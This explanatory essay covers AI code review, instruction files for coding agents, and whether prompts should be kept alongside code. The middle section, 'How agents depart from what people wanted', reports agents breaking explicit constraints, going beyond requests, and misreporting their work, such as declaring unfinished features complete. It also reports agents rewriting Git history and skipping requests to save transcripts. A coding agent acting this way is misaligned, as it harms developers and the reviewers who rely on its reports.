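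Other tests give lower figures. In March, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reported that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In November, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found that the best of nine systems detected about a third of known defects. They tested older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2, which either made a single pass over the diff or revised their own first review, whereas Yang and colleagues' reviewers could search the whole project. Pereira and colleagues also tested the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist. On average, AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judges its AI reviewer by whether the comments seem sensible could badly overestimate how many defects it finds.

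A reviewer can find a bug and still let it through. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Haiku, the smallest of the three, accepted 28 of them at its high effort setting, and had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the faulty behaviour as outside the task. The Claude Code team's rule that open findings block a merge would probably stop some of these patches, since a person or an agent would have to deal with the finding first.

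### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

Every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, which also writes most of the code. paddo objects that votes from copies of one model are not independent, because the copies share the same blind spots. Anyone can add a model from another company as a reviewer, as paddo did. In five weeks of logs, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it 51 times. In 45 of those reviews, the other model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29, at least one confirmed bug was serious. One of the serious bugs counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

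The logs suggest that a second review is worthwhile, but they don't show that it has to come from a different model. paddo did not compare these reviews with a second Claude review, which might have found some of the same bugs. Some code had also changed between the two reviews, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. paddo's repeated coding trials are better evidence about shared blind spots, although they tested writing code rather than reviewing it. Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four runs, and a Gemini model passed them every time. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises the same concern about related authors and reviewers, and proposes testing it by planting known defects and comparing reviewers from the same model, a related one and an independent one.

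### What happens when projects adopt AI reviewers

Project histories add to benchmarks by showing what people do with an AI reviewer's comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 public projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did.

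A rejected suggestion is not necessarily wrong. Authors can ignore a machine without the awkwardness of ignoring a colleague, and AI reviewers may make more suggestions than anyone wants. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) argues that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security. The conversations are also a poor guide to how today's AI reviewers handle agent-written code, because they end in November 2025, before the improvement that Yang and colleagues measured, and almost all of the AI reviews in them were of code from human accounts.

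In July, the same research group published *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of whether AI reviewers change the review process. It followed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects from the time before AI reviewers, through early ones based on language models, to agents that can look up files and run tools. In two of the three groups of projects, reviews that an AI agent started, or that involved several agents, reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone. Quality did not improve, and it was lower for most combinations of people and AI reviewers than for people alone.

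Both results depend heavily on how the study measured speed and quality. Zhong and colleagues divided the time to a decision by the number of lines changed, so a two-day review of 2,000 lines counts as ten times faster than a two-day review of 200. AI agents tended to review larger changes, which makes their reviews look fast. For quality, the study counted warning signs in the process, such as a missing description or a wait of more than two days. These signs also include a change of more than 500 lines and a reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests, which an AI reviewer does automatically if a project runs it on every pull request. The study gives no reason to expect that adding an AI reviewer improves reviews, but it didn't count bugs, so it cannot show that more got through.

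### Does a person have to read the code?

Some projects and researchers want a person to read every change, and Google's and LLVM's rules come close to requiring this. Pereira and colleagues conclude from their results that AI reviewers should assist people, not decide what to merge. But requiring approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the change. Before Vercel changed its process, people approved more than half of the pull requests in its largest repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel calls this theatre, although some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. Five hours of reading a day is also more than most people can do well, and AI assistance may not shorten that time much. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which expert developers with AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and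 saved no time.

The Claude Code team and Vercel think that how much code people read should depend on risk. Wang and two co-authors call whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. In July, members of the Claude Code team told Willison that people still reviewed critical changes by hand, while the team increasingly relied on automated review for the product's "outer layers". Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that people and AI reviewers put more effort into complex changes.

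The main objection is that nobody may notice when the classifier is wrong. Vercel gives its engineers a link to report a bad label, but they can report only the changes they look at. A random check would help. If the illustrative team had someone read one in twenty of the changes that need no reader, it would take about an hour a day and give an estimate of how many of them are risky. Human reviewers can also miss problems in the high-risk group. Vercel's only rollback involving an incident during the trial came from a change that the classifier had correctly labelled high risk and a person had reviewed and approved.

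The most radical position is that no person needs to read code. Yang and colleagues call this a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews everything with little or no supervision. paddo works in roughly this way, with no other person involved in most projects, and the Claude Code team and Vercel do so for their lowest-risk changes. In favour of this approach, the best AI reviewer's recall rose by 24 percentage points in about five months, and it finds many bugs that human reviewers miss. Yang and colleagues still conclude that people should stay involved, because the best reviewer misses more than a fifth of the bugs that people found and does worse on private code.

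A perfect AI reviewer would answer that objection, but the team would still lose its shared understanding of the program. Osmani, one of Wang's co-authors, describes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) how teams used to learn how their system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. The Claude Code team acknowledges this purpose of review, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team also says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was probably true of large programs before coding agents too, and a programmer can now ask an agent to explain any part of the code. A team needs someone to understand each part, including the reasons that the code doesn't contain.

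AI reviewers contribute little to that understanding. In the 278,790 conversations, more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements, while people also asked questions and passed on knowledge. Of the conversations that an AI reviewer started, between 85% and 87% ended with its first comment. If the classifier had not sent Ruth's fix to anyone, Piet would never have asked the question that put the door locks into the commit message. The omission would not have caused a test failure or a revert.

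## What do developers tell their agents, and how much of it shows in the diff?

Ruth had to interrupt the agent that fixed the October bookings to tell it about the door locks. A correction like hers is one of several layers of instruction, and reviewers can see some layers much more easily than others.

The agent reads its instruction files before anyone types a prompt. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code combines an organisation-wide file, the user's personal file, the project's shared file and a private file for that user's work on the project. A reviewer who looks in the repository will normally find only the shared file, and the agent may not have read even that. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no CLAUDE.md, so a developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md switches off the shared rules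 and gets no warning.

The remaining layers, which build up during the session, are the opening request, a plan the agent proposes and the person approves, answers to the agent's questions, and corrections.

### A requirement that arrives late

Suppose Ruth asks the agent to let clubs cancel a booking online until 24 hours before it starts. The agent reads the code and proposes a cancel button, a function that deletes the booking, and an email to the club. It also asks whether cancelling one week of a weekly booking should end the whole series. Ruth answers that it should end only that week's booking, and she approves the plan. The agent writes the code and reports that all tests pass.

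Ruth tries the button and then types a correction. Cancelled bookings have to stay in the database, because the city pays half the rent for youth teams and checks the cancellations every January. The agent rewrites the function, hides cancelled bookings from the calendar and reports that it has finished. The diff now contains this function:

```
+def cancel(booking, now):
+    if booking.start - now < timedelta(hours=24):
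+        raise TooLateToCancel()
+    booking.status = "cancelled"
+    booking.save()
```

Ruth's correction replaced a deletion with the line that sets the status. Piet will never see the deletion, and he would probably have approved it just as readily, since the code doesn't mention the city. In two years, a programmer who writes a job to clear out old cancelled bookings would destroy the city's evidence. Piet may still find a fault that Ruth and the agent missed. The door locks read the same bookings, so the hall might now open for a team that has cancelled.

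| Layer | What it contributed | What Piet can see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared instruction file | How to run the tests | The file, in the repository |
| Ruth's personal instruction file | A preference for short functions | Nothing |
| Opening request | The 24-hour limit | The number, without a reason |
| Approved plan | Button, function and email | The result, unless Ruth saved the plan as a file |
| Answer to a question | Cancel one week only | The behaviour, if he thinks to check it |
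| Correction | Keep cancelled bookings | The new status, without the city's checks |

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) divides a prompt into what it refers to, the context it supplies, the constraint it sets and the way it steers the exchange. Ruth's correction referred to cancelled bookings, supplied the city's checks as context, set the constraint that the bookings must stay, and redirected work the agent had already done. The code shows the constraint but not the context. The scheme comes from 380 prompts by ten developers, so it is better as a vocabulary than as a measurement of how people prompt. One of the ten passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, which suggests that asking the developer won't always recover what the diff leaves out.

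Zhang and Sun (2026) call code "a lossy record of intent" in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*. Agents' commit messages seldom supply the missing intent. According to *Lore* (2026), a proposal for recording decisions in Git, they typically summarise the diff, like the change descriptions that Kenton Varda banned.

### How much of a session is correction?

Developers seldom put the whole task into their first message. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 74,998 messages that developers had written to Cursor and GitHub Copilot in their code editors and later saved in public repositories. A language model labelled the messages, and one message could have several labels. Developers asked for something new in only 5.9% of messages. They asked for changes to existing work in 24.8%, reported that something was broken in 24.0%, and redirected an assistant whose code ran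 but didn't do what they wanted in 7.2%. In 6.1%, they set limits on what the assistant might do, such as "only analyze; do not modify the code".

Many corrections make no sense on their own. "Nope, still gray" sets a requirement, but a reviewer would need the previous few messages to know what should have stopped being grey. Two-thirds of these repositories had a single contributor, so most developers probably had no reviewer to write for.

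*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of complete sessions from developers who work with an agent on their own computers. Its current version contains almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 prompts, or about 13 per session. The sessions come from about 700 public repositories whose developers chose to install a tool that records sessions and links them to commits. The most common specific purpose of a prompt, at 18.2%, was to understand existing code. Such prompts may leave no trace in a diff, although the answers can determine what the developer asks for next.

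Baumann and colleagues sort sessions into three modes by who wrote the committed code. In human-only sessions, people wrote all of it and used the agent for other work, such as explanations or debugging. In collaborative sessions, both contributed. In "vibe coding" sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines.

| Coding mode | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that reached a commit | New security findings per 1,000 added lines |
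|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25.0% | – | 0.12 |
| Collaborative | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

The share of vibe coding rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months, but these developers still steered their agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, at similar rates in all three modes. Corrections like Ruth's are therefore very common. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so answers like hers about the weekly series are rare.

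The pushback figure includes users who changed their minds about what they wanted, so it is not an error rate for agents. A small language model labelled the prompts, and on a test set of 100 it agreed with people about what counted as pushback 79% of the time. The timing of interruptions is more informative. The step in which Claude Code presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Many developers evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it starts work, and the rejected plan does not appear in the diff.

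Across all modes, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit, so the diff a reviewer sees leaves out about 40% of them. Agents rewrote about 8% themselves, and people deleted about 30%. In the first release of the data, in April, the survival rate was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed, from 205 repositories to 707 and from 85% Claude Code sessions to 69%. The higher survival rate in vibe coding is also ambiguous, since people may have kept more code because it was better or because they looked at it less.

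The security findings come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns. Vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many findings per line as human-only commits, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A third of all new findings concerned the practice, in GitHub's automation files, of referring to outside code by a label that its owner can later attach to different code. The overall rate was 0.13, so close to the human-only rate that vibe-coded commits can have supplied only a few per cent of the lines. The other sessions evidently led to far more code each. If that code included large imported or generated files, they would have lowered the rate per line without anyone having written safer code.

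Developers who publish their sessions are also unusual. They are early adopters working on public code, and 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. A developer who throws away everything the agent wrote makes no commit, so that session never enters the data. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are.

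### Runs that failed

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by collecting logs that GitHub already makes public. The dataset covers 635,886 agent runs on GitHub's own servers, nearly all by Copilot's agent, in 40,565 public repositories with at least ten stars. The paper calls each run, from one request to the end of the work that follows, a "session", and uses "task" for what SWE-chat calls a session. A task averages 1.7 runs, while a SWE-chat session averages about 13 prompts. People seem to steer an agent much less when it works on a remote server than when it works in front of them, though they may also give the remote agent simpler jobs.

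Each log entry holds a user's message, the result of a command or other tool, or a piece of the agent's output. The output can include the agent's reasoning, the tools it called and the amount of text it processed. Runs averaged 45.6 tool calls, from opening files to posting comments.

About half of the runs started on a pull request, most often because someone mentioned the agent in a comment (29.5%) or a review (12.8%). Another 18.0% started when a developer assigned the agent an issue (a written bug report or feature request), and 15.9% started from a prompt on GitHub's website. A failed automated check triggered 1.9%. Many of these instructions are therefore already where a reviewer would look, unlike the corrections on Ruth's laptop. However, the dataset's record of a run often lacks the triggering comment and the instruction file, which may then appear only in the log.

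AgentLogs includes runs that ended in an error and runs whose pull request nobody merged. These runs help show which instructions work. Suppose a vague request fails nine times in ten and a precise one fails only one time in ten. A collection of merged code would contain only the successes of each, so the vague request would look as good as the precise one. Failed runs also record attempts that a later agent or person might otherwise repeat.

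### How agents depart from what people wanted

The group behind *Programming by Chat* examined such failures in 20,574 sessions, combining newly collected chats with the first release of SWE-chat. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a language model find episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates as unsupported by the conversation, which left 16,118 episodes. Human checkers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine. An episode could belong to more than one category:

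| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete although a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
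| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current files |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the slide format when asked why a slide was landscape |
| Ran commands incorrectly | 2.9% | Used syntax from a different command line |

A careful reviewer could find the wrong year in the diff. Endless scrolling is harder to catch, because the code may work perfectly and only the developer knows that they wanted pages. The same is generally true of the two largest categories, broken constraints and misread requests, which a reviewer can't recognise without knowing what the developer asked for.

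The percentages describe complaints, so they leave out anything that developers fixed silently or never noticed. Small coding errors are easy to fix by hand, so their true share is probably higher. Another main result is that 91.5% of the episodes with a visible resolution ended after the developer pushed back. But Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer had objected, so this result is a poor measure of how often agents correct themselves unprompted.

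Most episodes (90.5%) wasted effort and reduced trust but did not damage the code or any other system. In 11 cases the damage was hard to reverse, for example because the agent had rewritten the Git history and deleted uncommitted work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but broken constraints made up a growing share of the episodes. Broken constraints were also more common in command-line sessions (49.5%) than in code editors (32.3%). As agents get better at writing code, the remaining complaints seem to be more about whether they followed instructions.

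### Do agents obey instruction files?

A standing instruction should at least save people from repeating themselves. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 6,541 agent commits from 268 public repositories, matching each commit to the version of the instruction file in force at the time. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and classified 6,552 as explicit, requiring a concrete action, and leaving evidence in the changed files when followed. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because clean code doesn't show whether the agent ran the linter.

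A second model then wrote a small checking program for each instruction. This left 2,053 instructions with both an acceptable program and at least one applicable commit. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every applicable commit, 8.3% in some but not all, and 37.3% in none. They complied more often with instructions about how to write the code (63.6% on average) than with those about testing (49.2%).

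Part of this all-or-nothing pattern comes from the method. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and a quarter had exactly one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Voria and colleagues restricted the analysis to instructions with at least five commits, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. But a manual check found that only 71% of the checking programs tested what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement, which could make an instruction look as if agents never followed it. Other programs were too lenient. The study also has no comparison showing what the agents would have done without the file. It is good evidence that compliance varies greatly between instructions, but much weaker evidence for the exact shares.

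In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these difficulties with a controlled experiment on one rule that is trivial to check. They added a line to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks, requiring the comment `# @tracked` in every Python function the agent added or changed. A session passed only if every such function had the comment. With a direct command, Claude Opus 5 passed 78.0% of the time, and adding a reason made no real difference (77.2%). When the rule began "If you add or modify a Python function", the rate fell to 64.2%.

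The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was much more sensitive to wording. It passed 71.6% of the time with the direct command, 49.4% with a reason attached, 35.6% with the condition and 17.3% when the rule was a prohibition beginning with "Never". Two models with downloadable weights, running in a different tool, never got above 21%. The test used only one sentence for each style, so some of these differences may come from the particular sentence. Even at the best result's 22% failure rate, a team that relies on its instruction file and whose agents open 30 pull requests a day would get six or seven a day that break a simple, unambiguous rule.

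Agents follow rules more often when automatic checks enforce them than when the rules are only in the prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, which turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance reached 88.3% with the checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The paper also cites an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex usually followed an instruction file that was out of date, so teams also have to delete old rules.

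### Where an instruction belongs

A correction affects only the session in which someone types it. If Ruth's colleagues run twenty sessions tomorrow, none of those agents will have the instruction to keep stored times in UTC unless somebody has written it down outside the conversation. A correction is worth recording if the next agent would need it too.

If the answer is yes and a program can check the rule, it belongs in a test or other automated check that blocks the merge. Ruth could write a test that fails whenever the program stores a time in anything but UTC. The rule should also go in the shared instruction file, so that the agent doesn't waste an hour writing code that uses local times before the test fails. Rules that require judgement, such as which part of the code should handle refunds, can go only in the file. Each rule in the file should be a direct command for one action, without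 "if needed" or "where appropriate". Human readers will also want the reason, but including it in the same sentence as the rule lowered Sonnet 5's compliance. Putting the reason in a separate sentence might avoid this, although Tsuchida and colleagues didn't test that.

The shared file should stay short. Voria and colleagues cite an evaluation in which instruction files raised costs by about 20% and improved success only when developers had written them, and then only slightly, though other studies have found savings. Because the file is in the repository, changes to it can go through review like any others. Personal files should hold only preferences that a reviewer doesn't need to know, such as how long the agent's replies should be.

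Requirements for a single feature would clutter a file that the agent reads in every session. The 24-hour limit, the single week and the city's January checks belong in the issue or in a written specification that Ruth links from the pull request. Many developers already have their agents write something similar. In *Programming by Chat*, 6.9% of messages asked for documentation, often plans or lists of requirements that an agent could read in a later session. Such a plan goes out of date with the first correction, so Ruth would have to update it before she opens the pull request. She could ask the agent to list every requirement she added, then check the list against her messages. The reason for keeping cancelled bookings should also go in a comment beside the line that sets the status, where the programmer who wants to clear them out will see it.

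After that, the conversation contains plenty that Ruth doesn't need to copy, such as pasted error messages, requests to continue and questions about how the calendar works. It also contains the version that deleted bookings and any requirement she forgot to write down.

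## Why keep the prompts, and could they replace the code as the source?

Kenton Varda, the engineer who banned AI-written change descriptions from his team, had earlier published a much-discussed record of his own prompts. In early 2025 he used Claude to write most of an OAuth library for his employer, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. OAuth is a standard that lets people give one program access to their account on another service without sharing their password. The program receives a token, a long random string that it sends with each request. Cloudflare's library implements the service that issues the tokens. In the library's description, Cloudflare (2025) refers readers to the commit history to see how its engineers prompted Claude and what code it produced.

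Developers had shared conversations with AI before Varda did. DevGPT, a dataset from 2024, collects ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to in commits, issues, pull requests and elsewhere. A reader had to follow each link and work out which parts of the conversation had ended up in the code. Varda instead put his prompts in the commit messages, next to the changes they had produced.

### Three commits

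One commit encrypts the data that an application stores with each user's permission. In his first prompt, Varda told Claude to encrypt the data once, with a single key, and store an encrypted copy of that key for each valid token, so that only someone with a token could read the data. Claude's first attempt made Varda realise that he had forgotten about a function that lists a user's permissions. The function has no token, so it could no longer return the data, and Varda told Claude to make it return less.

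The next version had a serious flaw. It locked the key with a hash of the token, a fingerprint calculated from the token. The library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored that ID beside the locked keys, so anyone who copied the database could have unlocked everything. Varda explained the problem, rejected a slow repair that only makes sense for weak passwords, and asked for a faster one. The commit message contains all five prompts, with short notes on what Claude did in between. A programmer who later wants to simplify how the key is locked can read there why using that hash is unsafe.

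In another commit, Varda had Claude remove a "backup" copy of an encryption key. Claude had stored it where anyone could read it without a token, which defeated the encryption. Varda wrote in the commit message that reviewing Claude's code for security was clearly still important.

A third commit, which infinitebattery quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, is titled "Fix Claude's bug manually". Varda had prompted Claude several times to fix a bug from the previous commit, but "it kept doing the wrong thing", so he wrote the fix himself. The commit message doesn't include the failed prompts. Even this unusually open history is therefore incomplete, and rerunning its prompts would produce a program without that fix.

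### What the prompts taught, and what the experts missed

Thought Eddies (2025), a programmer's blog, found that the prompts made it much easier to see what the author intended and to imagine how to prompt an agent for something similar. Many readers searched them for techniques. Varda said in *Cloudflare's OAuth provider written by Claude* that he had none: "I just talked to it like I'd talk to a human." His knowledge of cryptography probably mattered more than his phrasing. One commenter on *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library* (itsadok, 2025) said the main lesson was that people use these models well when they are competent to review the results.

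But competent reviewers still missed a flaw in a basic security check. Cloudflare says in its description of the library that security experts reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards. When a user approves a program's request, the OAuth service sends the user's browser to an address the program gave, with a code the program can exchange for a token. The service must first check that the program registered this address, or an attacker can substitute their own. Cloudflare's library checked the address only later, when the program exchanged the code.

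Cloudflare described the flaw in NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. An attacker could have stolen a user's credentials by luring the user to a malicious website, if the application automatically approved programs that the user had approved before. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025) lists every version of the library before 0.0.5 as affected. The library's author said he was well aware of the requirement and had thought about it a lot, but "flubbed it".

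Reading every line of code doesn't reveal that a line is missing. A reviewer would have had to check the code for each of the standard's requirements, and the prompts would have helped little with that.

### The least record for each purpose

A complete session log serves almost any purpose, but it can be very long. A commenter in infinitebattery's thread found that the prompts needed to get the right result were longer in total than the code. Most reasons for keeping prompts require much less than the full log.

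A programmer who finds an odd piece of code wants to know the intent behind it. *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* compares the end of a session to the departure of a colleague who knew the full context. Willison (2025) says in *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* that he used to record requests and decisions in issues, but those discussions now happen in Claude Code. The minimum record is a sentence giving the reason, in the commit message or next to the code. For Ruth's booking fix, that sentence is the one about the door locks. The conversation is a backup in case nobody wrote the sentence.

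Debugging sometimes requires the wording of the prompts. Suppose bookings in Lisbon are an hour off. Tests and `git bisect` can find the faulty change without the prompts. The prompts then show whether Ruth had told the agent that every hall is in Vienna or the agent ignored a correct instruction. If the mistake was Ruth's, she should check her other sessions for it. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, similarly wants later researchers to be able to search old prompts for misconceptions that led to incorrect methods. The conversation behind the faulty commit is enough for this. The full log is needed only to check what the agent did, such as whether it really ran a test.

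A few sessions are enough for teaching colleagues, but they should be complete. *Sharing Claude transcripts* describes a company where employees can add a session of their choice to an internal website with one command. The author asks the heaviest users to share their sessions in order to copy their practices. Massey (2025), in *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, wanted complete records to review and show to others, and first told Claude Code to keep them. It skipped this or wrote summaries instead, so it is safer to have an ordinary program copy the records. Sessions used for teaching don't need a link to any commit, but they should include the wrong turns, because learners also need to see how someone recovers from them.

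Later agents can also use what earlier ones worked out. *Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* was written by someone helping to build Polygraph, a product that links sessions about similar code so that a new session can start from them. It still recommends giving agents a distilled version. The log of Ruth's fix includes the abandoned plan to store local times, and an agent that finds that passage in a search might miss her objection further down. A short list of current requirements and rejected approaches, with reasons, is the minimum record and probably also the best one. But someone has to keep it up to date, as with an instruction file.

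Names are usually enough to assign responsibility. Under rules like LLVM's, the history needs to show only who submitted a change and who approved it. The prompt matters when people disagree about who made a particular choice. For example, Cloudflare's library lets scripts on any website call it and read the replies, a setting that is often a sign of a mistake. The commit history shows that people, not Claude, chose it.

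Scientific research can require keeping the most records. Barnes, an astronomer, wants other researchers to be able to repeat an analysis from its data and scripts without any AI, which doesn't require the prompts. To reconstruct how the software was developed, they need the instruction files, the full conversation and the name of the model used for each prompt. They also need a log of every file change, because researchers make some changes by hand. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for trust in AI-assisted analyses. The top level requires a public archive that includes the conversations, and confirmation from several independent researchers that they have regenerated the analysis.

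### Could a team throw the code away?

In all these cases, the prompts accompany the code. Reiser (2026) goes further in *Prompts are source code* and regards the human's words and decisions as the real source of truth. Reiser built two production systems entirely with Claude Code, with more than 6,800 commits in total, and uses a script that saves each prompt to version control. Reiser objects to treating AI-generated code with the reverence people give to handwritten code, and ends by advising readers to "protect the thing that can't be regenerated".

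That is a good reason to keep the prompts. An agent can write a new cancellation function from Ruth's requests, but nobody can recover the city's January checks from the function. Throwing away the code would be safe only if an agent could recreate a program from the prompts that does the same thing.

Supporters of replacing code with prompts can compare agents to compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor. Programmers can delete a compiler's output because they can rebuild it from their code at any time. If agents translate English into Python, perhaps the English is the source and the Python is only output. Quesma's *Vibe coding needs git blame* (2026) rejects this analogy because building code gives the same result every time, or close to it, while an agent can write different code from the same prompt.

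The same prompt does not always produce the same program. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites measurements on requirements to which researchers had added an ambiguity. Two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two from different models on 57%. Some services let users turn off most of the randomness in a model's output, so that it gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt.

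Even then, a whole session is hard to rerun, because each correction responds to a particular piece of output. Ruth's order to keep the stored times in UTC would be pointless if the agent didn't try to change them in the rerun, and the agent might make a mistake that it didn't make the first time.

AI companies also withdraw old models, and customers usually have no copy, whereas a team can keep an old compiler for decades. A team can keep a model with downloadable weights, and Barnes prefers such models for research because they are more transparent. But a team that depended on one to rebuild its program would still have to choose between an ageing model and a newer one that might respond differently to the same prompts.

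The rules of a programming language also define what each statement does, so two compilers can produce different instructions that behave in the same way. No setting can give a prompt this advantage, because English has no such rules.

### The choices a prompt leaves open

If someone asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere from its radius, the agent has to decide what happens when the radius is −2. The function could report an error or return −33.51. Either choice is defensible, but the finished code doesn't show that there was a choice. Mitsui argues that such gaps in the request are unavoidable, since "a requirement that settled every such question would be the program".

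Mitsui's experiments used 40 small Python tasks, each with one open question. Each task had two reference programs that implemented different answers but were otherwise meant to behave the same, and an input on which their results differed. Mitsui could therefore run a program on that input to find out what answer it implemented, without using an AI judge.

Three models each wrote five sets of tests for every task, 600 sets in all. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished the two reference programs. The share ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% across models. An AI reviewer given the requirement, the tests and the code identified the open question in only 4 of 30 reviews. When Mitsui asked for gaps in the requirement instead, the reviewer identified the question in all 30, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that question.

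These rates don't carry over to software in general, because the functions are tiny and every task contains an open question by design. A request for a real feature probably leaves many more questions open, most of them trivial, and a person would have to pick out the few that matter.

Mitsui's remedy is to record each decision as a "decision pin", an example that a program can run. A model lists the open questions in a requirement, then writes two throwaway programs that each assume a different answer to one of them. If both programs give the same result on a test input, the process rejects that input and tries again. If the results differ, a person chooses one. The record for the sphere would contain the question about negative radii, the input −2 and the chosen result, which is an error.

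The process produced a pin for the intended question in 34 of the 40 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and in 36 with GPT-5.5. Used as tests, the pins classified 96% to 97% of 703 newly generated programs the same way as the benchmark. They worked no better as instructions than a carefully written sentence. The models followed each pin on its own input in all 210 attempts. On other inputs, a sentence that stated exactly which cases it covered matched the pins in every comparison. The advantage of a pin is that the same record can be used both to instruct the agent and to check the result. Mitsui did not measure how much work it would be for people to make the choices.

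Vaguer sentences sometimes failed, and one of them changed a function it was never meant to affect. A function called `octagonal_number` was supposed to accept fractions, so that 3.5 gave 29.75. Mitsui gave both models this rule along with eleven others, then removed the others one at a time:

| Rules given to the model | Result for 3.5 |
|---|---|
| The rule about fractions alone | 29.75 |
| All twelve rules | Error |
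| All except "invalid input must raise an exception" | 29.75 |
| All except any one of the other ten | Error |

Both models had treated a fraction as invalid input. When Mitsui asked them to find existing rules that conflicted with the one about fractions, neither found the conflicting rule in five attempts, but rerunning the saved example exposed the problem at once. Such damage was rare, and even rules written to oppose the recorded decisions overturned only 3 of 51. But a team that maintained its program in English would have to account for it, because a new sentence could change a function it doesn't mention, and rereading the text might not reveal the change.

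### Specifications with tests

Developers who work from detailed specifications have a good reply to much of this. They need only a program that meets the specification and passes the tests, so the code can vary and the model can change. A commenter in infinitebattery's thread recommends giving the AI tests or a specification and letting it find a solution, and had seen models improve greatly at this by mid-2025. Another, in itsadok's thread, describes a fuller routine in which the developer writes the requirements, divides them into tasks and lists what to test in each one. The tests come before the code, and a person checks every step.

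This works only for behavior that the tests check. Cloudflare's library was close to an ideal case. Varda estimated that it took a few days instead of weeks or months, partly because the standard was well known and the specification clear (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard required the address check and the author knew that, but the check was still missing. A test with an unregistered address would have exposed the omission, and would also expose it in any regenerated version. Mitsui's results suggest that teams can't leave the choice of tests entirely to the model, because it will often fail to test the questions that the requirement left open.

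Regenerating the code would also make it harder to review. Ruth's October fix changed ten lines. If her company had instead added a sentence about clock changes to a specification and regenerated the booking program, Piet would have had an entirely new program to review and would have had to trust the tests. `git blame` would show the latest regeneration for almost every line, and `git bisect` would end at a commit too large to search by hand. The new version could also lose behaviour that customers rely on but nobody specified. The old code preserves that behaviour even when everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

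None of this matters much for a script that formats one report, and its author can reasonably keep the request and throw away the script. But a team whose program has customers and years of stored bookings still needs the code as the source, with tests for the decisions the team has made and a written reason wherever the code doesn't make it clear.

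## How is a conversation attached to the code it produced?

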